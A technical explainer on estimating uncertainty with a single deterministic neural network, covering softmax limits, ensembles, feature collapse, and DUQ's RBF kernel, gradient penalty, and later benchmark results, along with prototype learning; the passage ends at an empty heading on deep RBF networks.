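# Class-centroid and feature-density methods for estimating uncertainty with a single neural network

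## What a single-network uncertainty score is meant to do

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as an image, and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list. Uncertainty estimation adds a number that helps the user judge how much to rely on the prediction. In medicine or automated driving, the user can then ignore a doubtful prediction or pass the case to a human expert. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) treats this use as essential for safety-critical work.

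The best-known techniques for estimating uncertainty run several networks, or run one network many times with random changes. A deterministic uncertainty method needs only one forward pass (one computation from input to output) through a single network with fixed weights. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) measures how far an input lies from learned class centroids, which are points that each represent a class. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) measures how dense the training data are around the input. Both methods apply these measurements to the network's internal representation of the input.

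### One image's path through a classifier

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits in grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each image enters the classifier as a list of 784 numbers. The feature extractor, which makes up nearly all of the network, turns this list $x$ into a shorter list $f(x)$, the feature vector. Suppose it has 512 entries. The output layer holds one weight vector $w_c$ for each digit $c$ and computes ten scores, $z_c = w_c \cdot f(x)$. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

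$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

For a cleanly written 3, the score $z_3$ is much higher than the other nine scores, and the probability of "3" is close to 1.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) illustrate it with a carelessly written digit that could be a 3 or an 8 in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, the paper that introduced DUQ. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, the preprint that introduced DDU, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) show a digit classifier pictures of clothing, such as a shoe, as examples of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs unlike those in the training data. The uncertainty about these inputs is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of training data or knowledge.

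Mukhoti and colleagues distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty by how each changes as training data is added. Epistemic uncertainty is high for an input unlike anything the network has seen, and falls once the network is trained on that input. Aleatoric uncertainty remains, because a thousand more handwritten digits that could be a 3 or an 8 would only confirm that people label them both ways. Mukhoti and colleagues add that aleatoric uncertainty is meaningful only for familiar inputs, since it describes how the labels for an input would vary, and a dataset of digits contains no distribution of labels for images of shoes.

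The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the examples suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either depending on the chosen model and features. A sharper scan of the same scrawl might settle whether it is a 3. In that case the uncertainty was reducible, though not by adding more scans of the old quality.

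### Why softmax probabilities are not enough

Softmax probabilities must sum to one, and the classifier has no output for "none of these", so it divides all the probability among the ten digits whatever the image shows. Low scores for every digit do not change this, because subtracting 50 from every $z_c$ leaves the probabilities the same.

A digit classifier comes closest to expressing ignorance when it assigns a probability of 0.1 to each digit. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a model has no information about an input beyond the rule that the probabilities sum to one, the uniform distribution minimizes the largest loss an adversary could inflict by choosing the true labels. But a uniform output would also be right for a digit smudged beyond reading, so the output alone doesn't show whether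 the model lacks knowledge about the input or the input is ambiguous.

Ordinary training gives no reason to expect a uniform output on a shoe, because the training loss only concerns training images. Liu and colleagues point out that the output layer computes confidence from an input's position relative to the decision boundaries, the surfaces where two classes tie, without using its distance from the training data. If only two classes compete and their scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring class gets a probability of 0.88. Doubling every entry of the feature vector raises the difference to 4 and the probability to 0.98. Confidence can therefore increase as an input moves away from everything in the training set.

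The usual summary of a softmax output is its entropy, $H[p] = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, which is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 3.32 bits when ten classes share it equally. An even split between the digits 3 and 8 gives 1 bit. Entropy tracks ambiguity fairly well for familiar inputs, but Mukhoti and colleagues found that the softmax entropy of the same OOD input could be anywhere from low to high across networks trained on the same data.

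### Deep ensembles and the entropy split

To build a deep ensemble, an engineer trains several networks from different random starting weights, usually on the same data in a different order, and averages their probabilities. The training data constrain the networks to similar predictions on familiar inputs but leave their predictions on unfamiliar inputs arbitrary. Disagreement between the networks therefore serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

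Write $p_m$ for the output of network $m$ out of $M$, and $\bar p$ for the average. The entropy of the average then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{predictive entropy}} = \underbrace{H[\bar p] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H[p_m]}_{\text{mutual information (epistemic)}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H[p_m]}_{\text{expected entropy (aleatoric)}}$$

The expected entropy is the doubt that each network has by itself, averaged over the networks. The mutual information is what remains, and it is zero if all the networks give the same output. (The name comes from Bayesian statistics, where the term measures how much learning the true label would reveal about the network's weights.) With two networks and two digits the arithmetic is short:

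| Network A (3 / 8) | Network B (3 / 8) | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The average prediction is an even split in every row, so predictive entropy alone cannot distinguish the rows. The first row represents the scrawled digit. The second shows how an ensemble might respond to the shoe, with each network giving a different wrong answer with high confidence. The last row shows a weakness of mutual information that Gillis and Trappenberg report from earlier critiques. The networks favour different digits, but each does so with low confidence, so mutual information barely reflects their disagreement.

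An ensemble of five networks also takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. Liu and colleagues note that if all the networks make the same confident mistake far from the training data, the ensemble makes it too. Still, deep ensembles are the usual standard of comparison. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested many methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in a benchmark study that accompanies the software package *probly*. A deep ensemble clearly beat the single-network baseline at recognizing inputs very unlike ImageNet's, but the single network was highly competitive when the task was to withhold the predictions most likely to be wrong. A method's rank can therefore depend on which task is tested, and the two tasks call for different measurements.

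### AUROC and calibration error

Tests of OOD detection mostly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. If three familiar images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and three OOD images score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the OOD image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it works equally well for distances, densities and probabilities, but it does not determine where to set an alarm threshold.

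An AUROC also depends on the pair of data sets being compared. Mukhoti and colleagues trained plain softmax classifiers on CIFAR-10, small colour photographs in ten classes, and used softmax entropy as the score. Its AUROC was 0.944 against photographs of house numbers and 0.894 against CIFAR-100, whose everyday objects look much more like the training images. With ImageNet classifiers and ImageNet-O, whose images were selected because classifiers mistake them for familiar classes, the AUROC was 0.507, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

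A high AUROC also doesn't prove that a score isolates epistemic uncertainty. In the house-number test, the ensemble's predictive entropy had a slightly higher AUROC (0.977) than its mutual information (0.972), even though predictive entropy mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues explain that curated datasets such as CIFAR-10 contain few ambiguous images. These datasets therefore have little aleatoric uncertainty, and including it in the score doesn't hurt detection.

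Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 predictions right at confidence 0.9 and 60 of 100 right at confidence 0.6. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.05.

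A predictor can have a low ECE without being accurate. Liu and colleagues observe that a predictor can ignore its input, guess according to the class frequencies and still be perfectly calibrated. With ten equally common digits, its confidence would be 10% and it would be right 10% of the time. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that ECE also depends on the choice of bins.

Most deterministic methods have a more basic problem, because they output a distance or a log-density, which is not a probability and so cannot be compared with accuracy. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, therefore measure something weaker, whether wrong predictions get higher uncertainty scores than right ones. They again use AUROC, with wrong and right predictions in place of OOD and familiar inputs. They call this property "calibration", which can be confused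 with the calibration that ECE measures.

### Feature collapse

DUQ and DDU compute their scores from the feature vector. If the feature extractor maps an image of a shoe to the same feature vector as an ordinary 7, any score computed from that vector will be the same for both images. Van Amersfoort and colleagues named this problem feature collapse, in which the extractor maps OOD inputs to the feature vectors of familiar ones.

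Ordinary training tends to make a classifier insensitive to some changes in its input, since it can discard anything that does not help to tell the classes apart. In one toy example, the input has two variables, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the label depends only on the sign of the first, apart from a little noise. The best classifier ignores the second variable, so it treats the input (1, 1000) as routine even though it lies a thousand standard deviations from anything in the training data. Whether that is a fault depends on facts outside the data. A doctor would want to know about such an extreme value if the second variable were a medical reading, but the classifier would be right to ignore it if the variable were the temperature on a distant planet. Making the features sensitive to every change in the input can also make accurate classification harder.

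The standard remedy is to require that distances between feature vectors correspond, at least loosely, to distances between inputs. For any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$L_1\, d(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; \lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2) \rVert \;\le\; L_2\, d(x_1, x_2), \qquad 0 < L_1 < L_2,$$

where $d$ is a distance between inputs and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are constants. This is the bi-Lipschitz condition. The lower limit, sensitivity, rules out collapse, because different inputs must have different features. The upper limit, smoothness, stops a trivial change in the pixels from throwing the features far off. Smoothness alone would not do: a function that sends every input to the same point is perfectly smooth.

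Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which make the condition easier to approach. Each block adds a correction to its input, $h(x) = x + g(x)$. If $g$ stretches the difference between any two inputs by at most a factor $\alpha < 1$, the block multiplies the distance between them by a factor between $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$, because the difference passes through unchanged and $g$ can cancel or add at most a fraction $\alpha$ of it. Spectral normalization keeps $\alpha$ down. At each training step, it estimates the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector (its largest singular value) and, if this value exceeds a chosen limit $c$, scales the matrix down to bring it to $c$. Liu and colleagues use this in SNGP, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, another deterministic method.

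The guarantee is loose, since over ten blocks with $\alpha = 0.5$ the proof allows a distance to shrink to about a thousandth of its size or grow almost 58-fold. The proof also assumes that features and inputs have the same number of dimensions, but 512 features cannot preserve every distance among images of 784 pixels. Liu and colleagues therefore aim for approximate preservation and choose $c$ by validation. If $c$ is above 1, the proof's lower bound no longer holds. According to the tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), the need to tune $c$ carefully may put practitioners off. The original SNGP paper, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), notes that the bound is sufficient but not necessary for the bi-Lipschitz condition, and leaves open whether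 the condition explains why such methods work.

### Three views and four disputes

Postels and colleagues sort deterministic methods by how they guard against collapse and how they compute the score. To guard against collapse, some methods tie feature distances to input distances. Others make the features retain information about the input, for example by training an extra branch of the network to reconstruct the image from the features. Discriminative methods compute the score from the model's own predictive output, while generative methods fit a probability distribution to the feature vectors. DUQ and DDU both tie feature distances to input distances, but DUQ is discriminative and DDU is generative.

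That difference reflects a disagreement about what makes a score work. DUQ is based on the view that training must use distance, so that the network learns to gather each class around its centroid. Mukhoti and colleagues hold that it is enough to train an ordinary softmax classifier with well-regularized features and then fit a density to those features. A third view is that the score's quality depends mainly on how the density is fitted, including how one estimates the covariances, whether one normalizes the features, and which layer they come from. If so, a score may perform poorly because the density fits badly, even when the features are good.

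Four disputes arise under all of these views. The first is whether density scores need regularized features at all, or whether the gains attributed to spectral normalization come from the architecture or the fit. The second is whether one network can separate missing knowledge from ambiguous data; van Amersfoort and colleagues concede that DUQ has no formal way of doing so. The third is whether the scores track errors, which Postels and colleagues doubt for images that change gradually away from the training data. The fourth is whether low feature density measures a lack of knowledge, since a classifier may handle a rare kind of input well and fail on a common one.

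## Training the distance into the network with DUQ

Softmax training only requires the feature vectors of a class to be on the correct side of the decision boundaries, not close together. An uncertainty score based on the distance from a new feature vector to a class average relies on clustering that this training doesn't enforce. DUQ therefore uses distance for classification as well as for uncertainty, so that training pulls the features of each image towards the centroid of its own class and away from the other centroids.

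When a model classifies by distance, its outputs also don't have to sum to one. If a feature vector lies far from all ten digit centroids, the model can give every digit a low score. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that with softmax, the only way to get evenly spread probabilities on unfamiliar images is to train on extra images and hope that the behaviour carries over to new ones.

### Why RBF outputs fell out of use

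DUQ revives an old design, the radial basis function (RBF) output, which gives each class a score that decays exponentially with the squared distance from the class centroid. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun et al., 1998) used such distances in a convolutional network, but researchers soon switched to softmax. Van Amersfoort and colleagues attribute the switch to saturating gradients and unstable centroids, which made RBF networks hard to train and scale up.

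Gradients saturate because an exponential curve is almost flat far from the centroid. If an image's features are in the wrong place, moving them slightly barely changes the score, so the images that most need correcting have the least influence on training. Training is also harder because the centroids shift while the network is adjusting its features to fit them. DUQ keeps the RBF output but changes the loss and how the centroids move.

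### The kernel

The feature extractor in DUQ is an ordinary network without its softmax layer. Each class $c$ has a centroid $e_c$, which is a list of $n$ numbers, and a weight matrix $W_c$ that converts the feature vector $f(x)$ into a list of the same length. The score for class $c$ is the kernel value

$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{D_c(x)}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad D_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\,\lVert W_c f(x) - e_c \rVert^2 .$$

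$D_c$ is the mean squared distance per coordinate, and the length scale $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls as that distance grows. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used $\sigma = 0.1$ in both of their image experiments, which makes the denominator 0.02:

| Mean squared distance | Typical gap in each coordinate | Kernel value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.01 |

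DUQ predicts the class with the highest kernel value and uses that value to measure its certainty. Suppose an image lies at 0.04 from the centroid for "7" and much further from every other centroid. DUQ predicts a 7, but the low kernel value of 0.14 shows that the image is unusual. Dividing the kernel values by their sum would turn 0.14 into nearly 1 and hide this, so DUQ leaves them as they are. An ambiguous digit that lies between two centroids also gets a low value, so the score mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

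The separate matrices $W_c$ let the model ignore a feature for one class while still using it for another. With a single shared space, the feature extractor would be more likely to discard such a feature altogether, and van Amersfoort and colleagues include the matrices partly to reduce feature collapse. The memory the matrices need grows with the number of classes. In the CIFAR-10 experiment each matrix is 512 by 512, so ten classes need 2.6 million weights, and a thousand would need 262 million.

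### The loss and the moving centroids

The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. With $y_c = 1$ for the correct class and 0 for the others,

$$L = -\sum_c \Big[\, y_c \log K_c + (1-y_c)\log(1-K_c) \,\Big].$$

If an image is 0.01 from its own centroid, 0.09 from one wrong centroid and very far from the rest, its loss is 0.50 for the correct class plus 0.01 for the wrong one. If the two distances were swapped, the loss would be 4.50 plus 0.93.

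For the correct class, the logarithm cancels the exponential and leaves $D_c/(2\sigma^2)$. The loss therefore rises in proportion to the squared distance, and its slope with respect to $D_c$ is 50 however far the features are from the centroid. A squared-error loss, $(1-K_c)^2$, would have a slope of only about 0.0004 at a mean squared distance of 0.25, so training would hardly move the features. The term for a wrong class does fade with distance, but this does no harm because features already far from a wrong centroid don't need to move farther away.

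DUQ does not train its centroids by gradient descent. Each centroid is a running average of the converted feature vectors $W_c f(x_i)$ from its class. After every batch (the small group of images used in one training step), DUQ updates a running count $N_c$ and a running sum $m_c$:

$$N_c \leftarrow \gamma N_c + (1-\gamma)\,n_c, \qquad m_c \leftarrow \gamma m_c + (1-\gamma)\sum_{i} W_c f(x_i), \qquad e_c = \frac{m_c}{N_c},$$

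where $n_c$ is the number of images of class $c$ in the batch and the sum runs over those images. Van Amersfoort and colleagues usually set $\gamma$ between 0.99 and 0.999. At 0.999 the weight of a batch halves only after about 700 further batches, so no single batch can move a centroid far.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues state that, if the network's weights stayed fixed, this rule would arrive at the centroids that minimize the loss. This is strictly true only for the part of the loss that pulls features towards the correct centroid, because the mean of a set of points has the smallest total squared distance to them. The part that pushes wrong classes apart would shift the best positions slightly. In practice, it drives the centroids further out with every batch, and they never settle. They stop this drift by adding a penalty on large weights in the feature extractor.

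With these changes, RBF outputs became trainable again, at least for ten classes. On FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, DUQ without a gradient penalty classified 92.4% of test images correctly, the same as a softmax version of the network. On CIFAR-10 it reached 94.2%, compared with 94.1% for softmax.

### The two-sided gradient penalty

The loss only concerns training images, so it does not by itself prevent feature collapse. Van Amersfoort and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the gradient of the summed kernel values with respect to the input:

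$$\lambda \left[\; \Big\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x) \Big\rVert^2 - 1 \;\right]^2 .$$

The gradient lists how fast the sum changes as each pixel changes. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty is zero when the squared length of the gradient is 1, and 0.5 when the squared length is 0 or 2. The penalty therefore discourages both too much and too little sensitivity to changes in the image. A one-sided penalty, $\lambda \max(0, \lVert\cdot\rVert^2 - 1)$, discourages only too much sensitivity, so it would be zero for a model whose output stays constant around every training image.

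The two-sided penalty conflicts with the classification loss. The kernel reaches its maximum of 1 at the centroid, so its gradient there is zero. An image mapped exactly onto its own centroid, with all the other centroids far away, has almost no classification loss but receives the full penalty for insensitivity. Training must balance the two terms, and accuracy drops somewhat as $\lambda$ rises.

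The penalty acts on the gradient of a single number, which points in one direction in the input space. For CIFAR-10 images, that space has 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel value, and the penalty has no effect on sensitivity in any direction at right angles to the gradient. A feature extractor could therefore satisfy the penalty while responding to one pattern of pixels and ignoring everything else. This makes the penalty much weaker than the bi-Lipschitz condition, which applies to every pair of inputs. Van Amersfoort and colleagues accept that, mathematically, the features could still collapse. They call their own explanation of the penalty speculative and say that more work is needed to explain why it seems to help.

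The DUQ paper also describes two alternatives with a better theoretical basis. The first requires the feature vector to be sensitive to changes in the input. This should be enough to prevent collapse, but computing the gradient of every feature takes a lot of computation, and estimates from random projections were too noisy. The method worked inconsistently on a toy problem and gave unsatisfactory results on larger data sets. The second is a reversible network, which cannot collapse because its input can be recovered exactly from its features. It gave strong results on the toy problem, but on images it needed a great deal of memory and did not achieve both good accuracy and good uncertainty, so it could not replace the looser penalty. The paper concludes that reducing the number of dimensions is an important part of why such models work.

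### The two-moons test

The toy problem, called two moons, consists of points in the plane that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a small DUQ network on 1,000 points and coloured the plane by the network's certainty. DUQ was certain on the crescents and uncertain everywhere else, including the gap between them. A deep ensemble was uncertain only along a diagonal line between the classes and remained certain far from any data. The problem is so simple that the networks in the ensemble all generalized in nearly the same way, although the researchers had removed the penalty on large weights to encourage them to differ.

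The result depended on the two-sided penalty. Without it, or with the one-sided version, regions of high certainty extended into parts of the plane with no data. The result also required a small length scale, between 0.05 and 0.5, although accuracy was the same for other values. This raises a concern about the image experiments, where van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the length scale by accuracy. They acknowledge that this may not give the best length scale for detecting OOD inputs, but report that it works well in practice.

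The two moons dataset shows what a distance score should look like, but DUQ is not needed to produce one there. Gaussian processes, an older family of statistical models whose predictions return to a default away from the data, give the same picture. However, they have been hard to scale to inputs with thousands of dimensions.

### Clothing against digits

In the first image experiment, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a network with three convolutional layers on FashionMNIST and tested whether its uncertainty separated unseen clothing from MNIST digits, a pair that previous work had found difficult. During testing, they rescaled the network's features using the average and spread from the training set. Many networks use statistics from the current batch instead, but that would have made the test artificially easy, because a batch made up entirely of digits could be identified from its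 statistics.

DUQ had an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.843 for the same network with a softmax output and 0.861 for an ensemble of five such networks. An earlier method with several added steps, which measures distance in the features of an already trained softmax network, scored 0.942, but it needs OOD images or a third data set for tuning. Only a method based on generative models, which learn to model the images themselves, scored higher, at 0.994, and it takes considerably more computation to train.

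This result is the best evidence for training with distance. Most of the improvement came from the RBF output, since DUQ without the gradient penalty had an AUROC of 0.948, 0.105 higher than softmax. The penalty added only 0.007 at its best setting, $\lambda = 0.05$, and lowered the AUROC when $\lambda$ was 0.2 or more.

Choosing $\lambda$ posed a problem of its own. Accuracy could not guide the choice, because the penalty lowers accuracy. Using the MNIST digits would have amounted to tuning on the test. Van Amersfoort and colleagues instead used a third data set, NotMNIST, and argue that the strategy is reasonable because the best setting for NotMNIST was also the best for MNIST. Their own numbers make this look partly lucky:

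| $\lambda$ | Accuracy | AUROC, NotMNIST (used for tuning) | AUROC, MNIST (the test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| 0.05 | 92.4% | 0.946 | 0.955 |
| 0.1 | 92.4% | 0.938 | 0.948 |
| 0.5 | 92.0% | 0.946 | 0.932 |
| 1.0 | 91.9% | 0.945 | 0.934 |

The settings 0.05 and 0.5 tie on NotMNIST, but one gives the best result on MNIST and the other the worst. For most settings, the AUROC on NotMNIST also varied by more than 0.01 between repeated runs, which is as large as most of the differences used to choose a setting.

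### Photographs against house numbers

The second experiment trained a larger network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 photographs and used SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, for the OOD images. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose $\lambda$ without a third data set. They looked for the value that made DUQ's uncertainty best separate right from wrong predictions on held-out CIFAR-10 images, and found that DUQ also detected OOD images well at such values. They prefer this approach because there is no obvious data set to tune on for the cases that matter, such as an unusual traffic situation or a scan showing a new disease.

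With $\lambda = 0.5$, DUQ scored 0.927 against SVHN. A plain softmax network scored 0.906, and ensembles of three, five and ten networks scored 0.926, 0.933 and 0.941. A single DUQ model therefore did about as well as an ensemble of three, but larger ensembles did better. DUQ was also less accurate, classifying 93.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 94.1% for softmax and 95.2% for an ensemble.

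Without the gradient penalty, DUQ scored only 0.861, well below softmax. The RBF output, which had produced nearly all of the improvement on clothing, made detection worse on photographs, and the penalty was needed to reverse the drop. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that variation within the classes is responsible. Photographs of dogs differ in breed, pose and background, and a loss that pulls them all towards one centroid rewards the network for discarding those differences. If so, training with distance can itself encourage the collapse that DUQ has to avoid.

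DUQ also separated CIFAR-10 from the house numbers in SVHN less completely than the summary score might suggest. Most CIFAR-10 images had kernel values close to 1, while van Amersfoort and colleagues describe the SVHN values as spread uniformly between 0 and 1. They take this as a sign that unfamiliar images end up away from all the centroids. But if the spread were uniform, about one house number in ten would still have a kernel value above 0.9.

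### What the penalty costs

Training with the penalty is slow because the computer must differentiate the output with respect to the pixels and then differentiate the result with respect to the weights. On the graphics card used for the original experiments, one pass through the training data took 21 seconds for a softmax network, 27 seconds for DUQ without the penalty and 103 seconds with it, almost as long as the 105 seconds for an ensemble of five. DUQ was much faster than the ensemble only at prediction, where it was about four times as fast, though 25% slower than a single softmax network.

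Recent measurements on larger images show the same pattern. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) compares the time and memory used by 13 methods on Stanford Dogs, a collection of dog photographs sorted by breed. DUQ took 248 seconds for one pass through the training data, compared with 36 seconds for ordinary softmax training, and used 27.3 gigabytes of memory, compared with 12.3. It was the slowest to train and used the most memory of the 13, and it ran out of memory when the batch size doubled from 128 to 256. Prediction took 52 seconds, the same as softmax. The extra training time and memory may be acceptable to a user who trains a model once and runs it for years, but they are harder to justify if DUQ's uncertainty scores are no better than those of softmax.

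### Later tests against stronger baselines

Two later studies compared DUQ with plain softmax networks, and neither found that DUQ had an advantage in OOD detection. Mukhoti and colleagues used a Wide-ResNet-28-10, which is larger than the ResNet-18 of the original experiment, and averaged over 25 runs. Hofman and colleagues used ResNet-18 and the published DUQ settings, with a length scale of 0.1 and a penalty weight of 0.5. The table compares their results with the original ones. The ensembles in van Amersfoort and colleagues and in Mukhoti and colleagues have five networks, and those in Hofman and colleagues have ten.

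| Study | Trained on | OOD images | DUQ | Softmax | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Amersfoort and colleagues | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.955 | 0.843 | 0.861 |
| van Amersfoort and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.927 | 0.906 | 0.933 |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.937 | 0.944 | 0.977 |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.921 |
| Mukhoti and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.868 | 0.884 | 0.901 |
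| Hofman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.872 | 0.901 |
| Hofman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | four less similar sets, averaged | 0.902 | 0.912 | 0.928 |

The Wide-ResNet results for DUQ and softmax against house numbers are close enough that variation between runs could explain the difference. DUQ scored 0.010 higher than in the original experiment and softmax scored 0.038 higher, so the better network removed DUQ's lead mainly by improving softmax. DUQ's deficit against CIFAR-100 is clearer. It was 0.035 behind softmax in one study and 0.015 behind in the other, with little variation between runs in either. The Wide-ResNet version of DUQ was also less accurate than softmax (94.6% versus 96.0%) and had a higher expected calibration error (1.55% versus 0.85%).

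Mukhoti and colleagues were proposing a competing method, which is a reason for caution about their baselines. But they included two of DUQ's four inventors, van Amersfoort and Yarin Gal, so unfamiliarity with DUQ is unlikely to explain its results. Hofman and colleagues had no rival method of this kind to promote and found the same ordering. Neither study repeated the FashionMNIST experiment, where DUQ's lead had been largest.

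### Trouble with many classes

When Mukhoti and colleagues tried to train DUQ on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, the one-against-rest loss did not converge, and they left DUQ out of that comparison. A possible reason is that, under this loss, each image produces one pull towards the correct centroid and 99 pushes away from wrong ones. The pushes are strongest at the start of training, because all the centroids begin near zero, so the wrong ones are close by.

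Hofman and colleagues found a similar contrast in active learning, in which the model repeatedly picks the unlabelled examples it is most uncertain about and is retrained once they are labelled. They scored each method by its average accuracy over the rounds. On CIFAR-10, a softmax network scored 0.794 when the examples were picked at random and 0.815 when it picked those with the smallest gap between its top two probabilities. DUQ scored 0.824 and a deep ensemble 0.843. This is DUQ's best recent result, and Hofman and colleagues name DUQ as one of two single-model methods that came close to ensembles.

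DUQ scored 0.202 on a table of measurements from images of printed capital letters, which has 26 classes, while a plain network that picked examples at random scored 0.934. A score that low means DUQ was failing as a classifier, however good its uncertainty estimates were. The number of classes may be only part of the reason, since the settings came from experiments on photographs and may suit tables badly. On another table with five classes, DUQ scored 0.803 and random picking scored 0.875. Three other methods that change the output layer or the loss also scored below 0.3 on the letters.

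### Attempts at repair

Later work first replaced DUQ's gradient penalty with spectral normalization, which limits the weights directly and so needs no gradients with respect to the pixels. Mukhoti and colleagues report that spectral normalization is significantly faster and makes training more stable, and that gradient penalties cause difficulties in networks with residual connections. In deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE, 2021), van Amersfoort and other colleagues also replaced the centroids with a Gaussian process trained on top of the network's features. Gillis and Trappenberg describe DUE as an extension of the same line of work, and they note that none of the methods in this family represents epistemic uncertainty with several separate peaks, as when the data support two quite different explanations.

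*Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) criticizes DUQ for adding a single RBF layer to ordinary linear layers, whose features remain prone to collapse, and for training that RBF layer heuristically. It proposes a network of several RBF layers, all trainable by backpropagation.

Stacking such layers can again make unfamiliar inputs hard to distinguish from familiar ones. An input far from every centroid in one layer produces outputs close to zero. If the network has also mapped a familiar class to zero, the next layer cannot separate the two. *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* reports that an earlier design for deep RBF networks lost the single-layer networks' ability to detect OOD inputs because it mapped some classes to zero.

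## Other ways to learn class prototypes that reject unfamiliar inputs

DUQ computes each class centroid as a running average of feature vectors. The alternative is to learn the coordinates of each class's point by gradient descent, along with the rest of the network's weights. Researchers usually call such a learned point a prototype. Training moves it to wherever the loss is lowest, which may not be the middle of the class, so the meaning of a distance to it depends on the loss.

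### Convolutional prototype learning

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning*, replaced the softmax layer of an image classifier with prototypes and assigned each image to the class of the nearest one. Suppose each class $c$ has one prototype $m_c$, at a squared distance $d_c = \lVert f(x) - m_c \rVert^2$ from an image's features. If the correct class is $y$, the loss is

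$$L = -\log \frac{e^{-\gamma d_y}}{\sum_k e^{-\gamma d_k}} + \lambda\, d_y .$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, with distances in place of scores, and $\gamma$ sets how sharply the probability falls with distance. The second term, the prototype loss, pulls the features and the correct prototype together.

The classification term pulls the correct class's prototype towards the image's features with a strength proportional to $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class, and pushes each other class's prototype away in proportion to that class's probability. At the same distance, an image with $p_y = 0.2$ pulls 80 times as hard as one with $p_y = 0.99$. Unlike in a running average, difficult images therefore have the most influence, and the prototype can end up off-centre. The prototype loss counteracts this because each of its gradient steps moves the prototype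 a fixed fraction of the way towards the features, much as a running average does.

The classification term also doesn't help reject unfamiliar inputs. With $\gamma = 1$, distances of 1 and 3 from two prototypes give the nearer class a probability of 0.88, and so do distances of 101 and 103. Yang and colleagues show that the boundaries between classes are still flat, as with softmax, and add the prototype loss to make each class compact.

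The networks were trained on MNIST digits and then tested on whether they rejected CIFAR-10 photographs. The table compares thresholds at which each network accepted about 99.2% of the digits.

| Network and score | Digits accepted | Photographs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax network, probability | 99.14% | 25.17% |
| Prototype network, probability | 99.21% | 96.31% |
| Prototype network, distance | 99.20% | 99.99% |

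Most of the improvement came from the training, since the prototype network rejected 96% of the photographs even when its probabilities had to sum to one. But this is an easy test, because photographs of animals and vehicles look nothing like handwritten digits.

The loss also works with many classes. On a dataset of handwritten Chinese characters with 3,755 classes, the prototype network classified 97.58% correctly, compared with 97.55% for softmax. DUQ's loss failed to converge with a hundred classes. One likely reason for the difference is that the probabilities limit the total push away from the wrong prototypes. The wrong classes' probabilities always add up to $1 - p_y$, which is also the factor that scales the pull towards the correct prototype.

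### Deep RBF networks with a reject option

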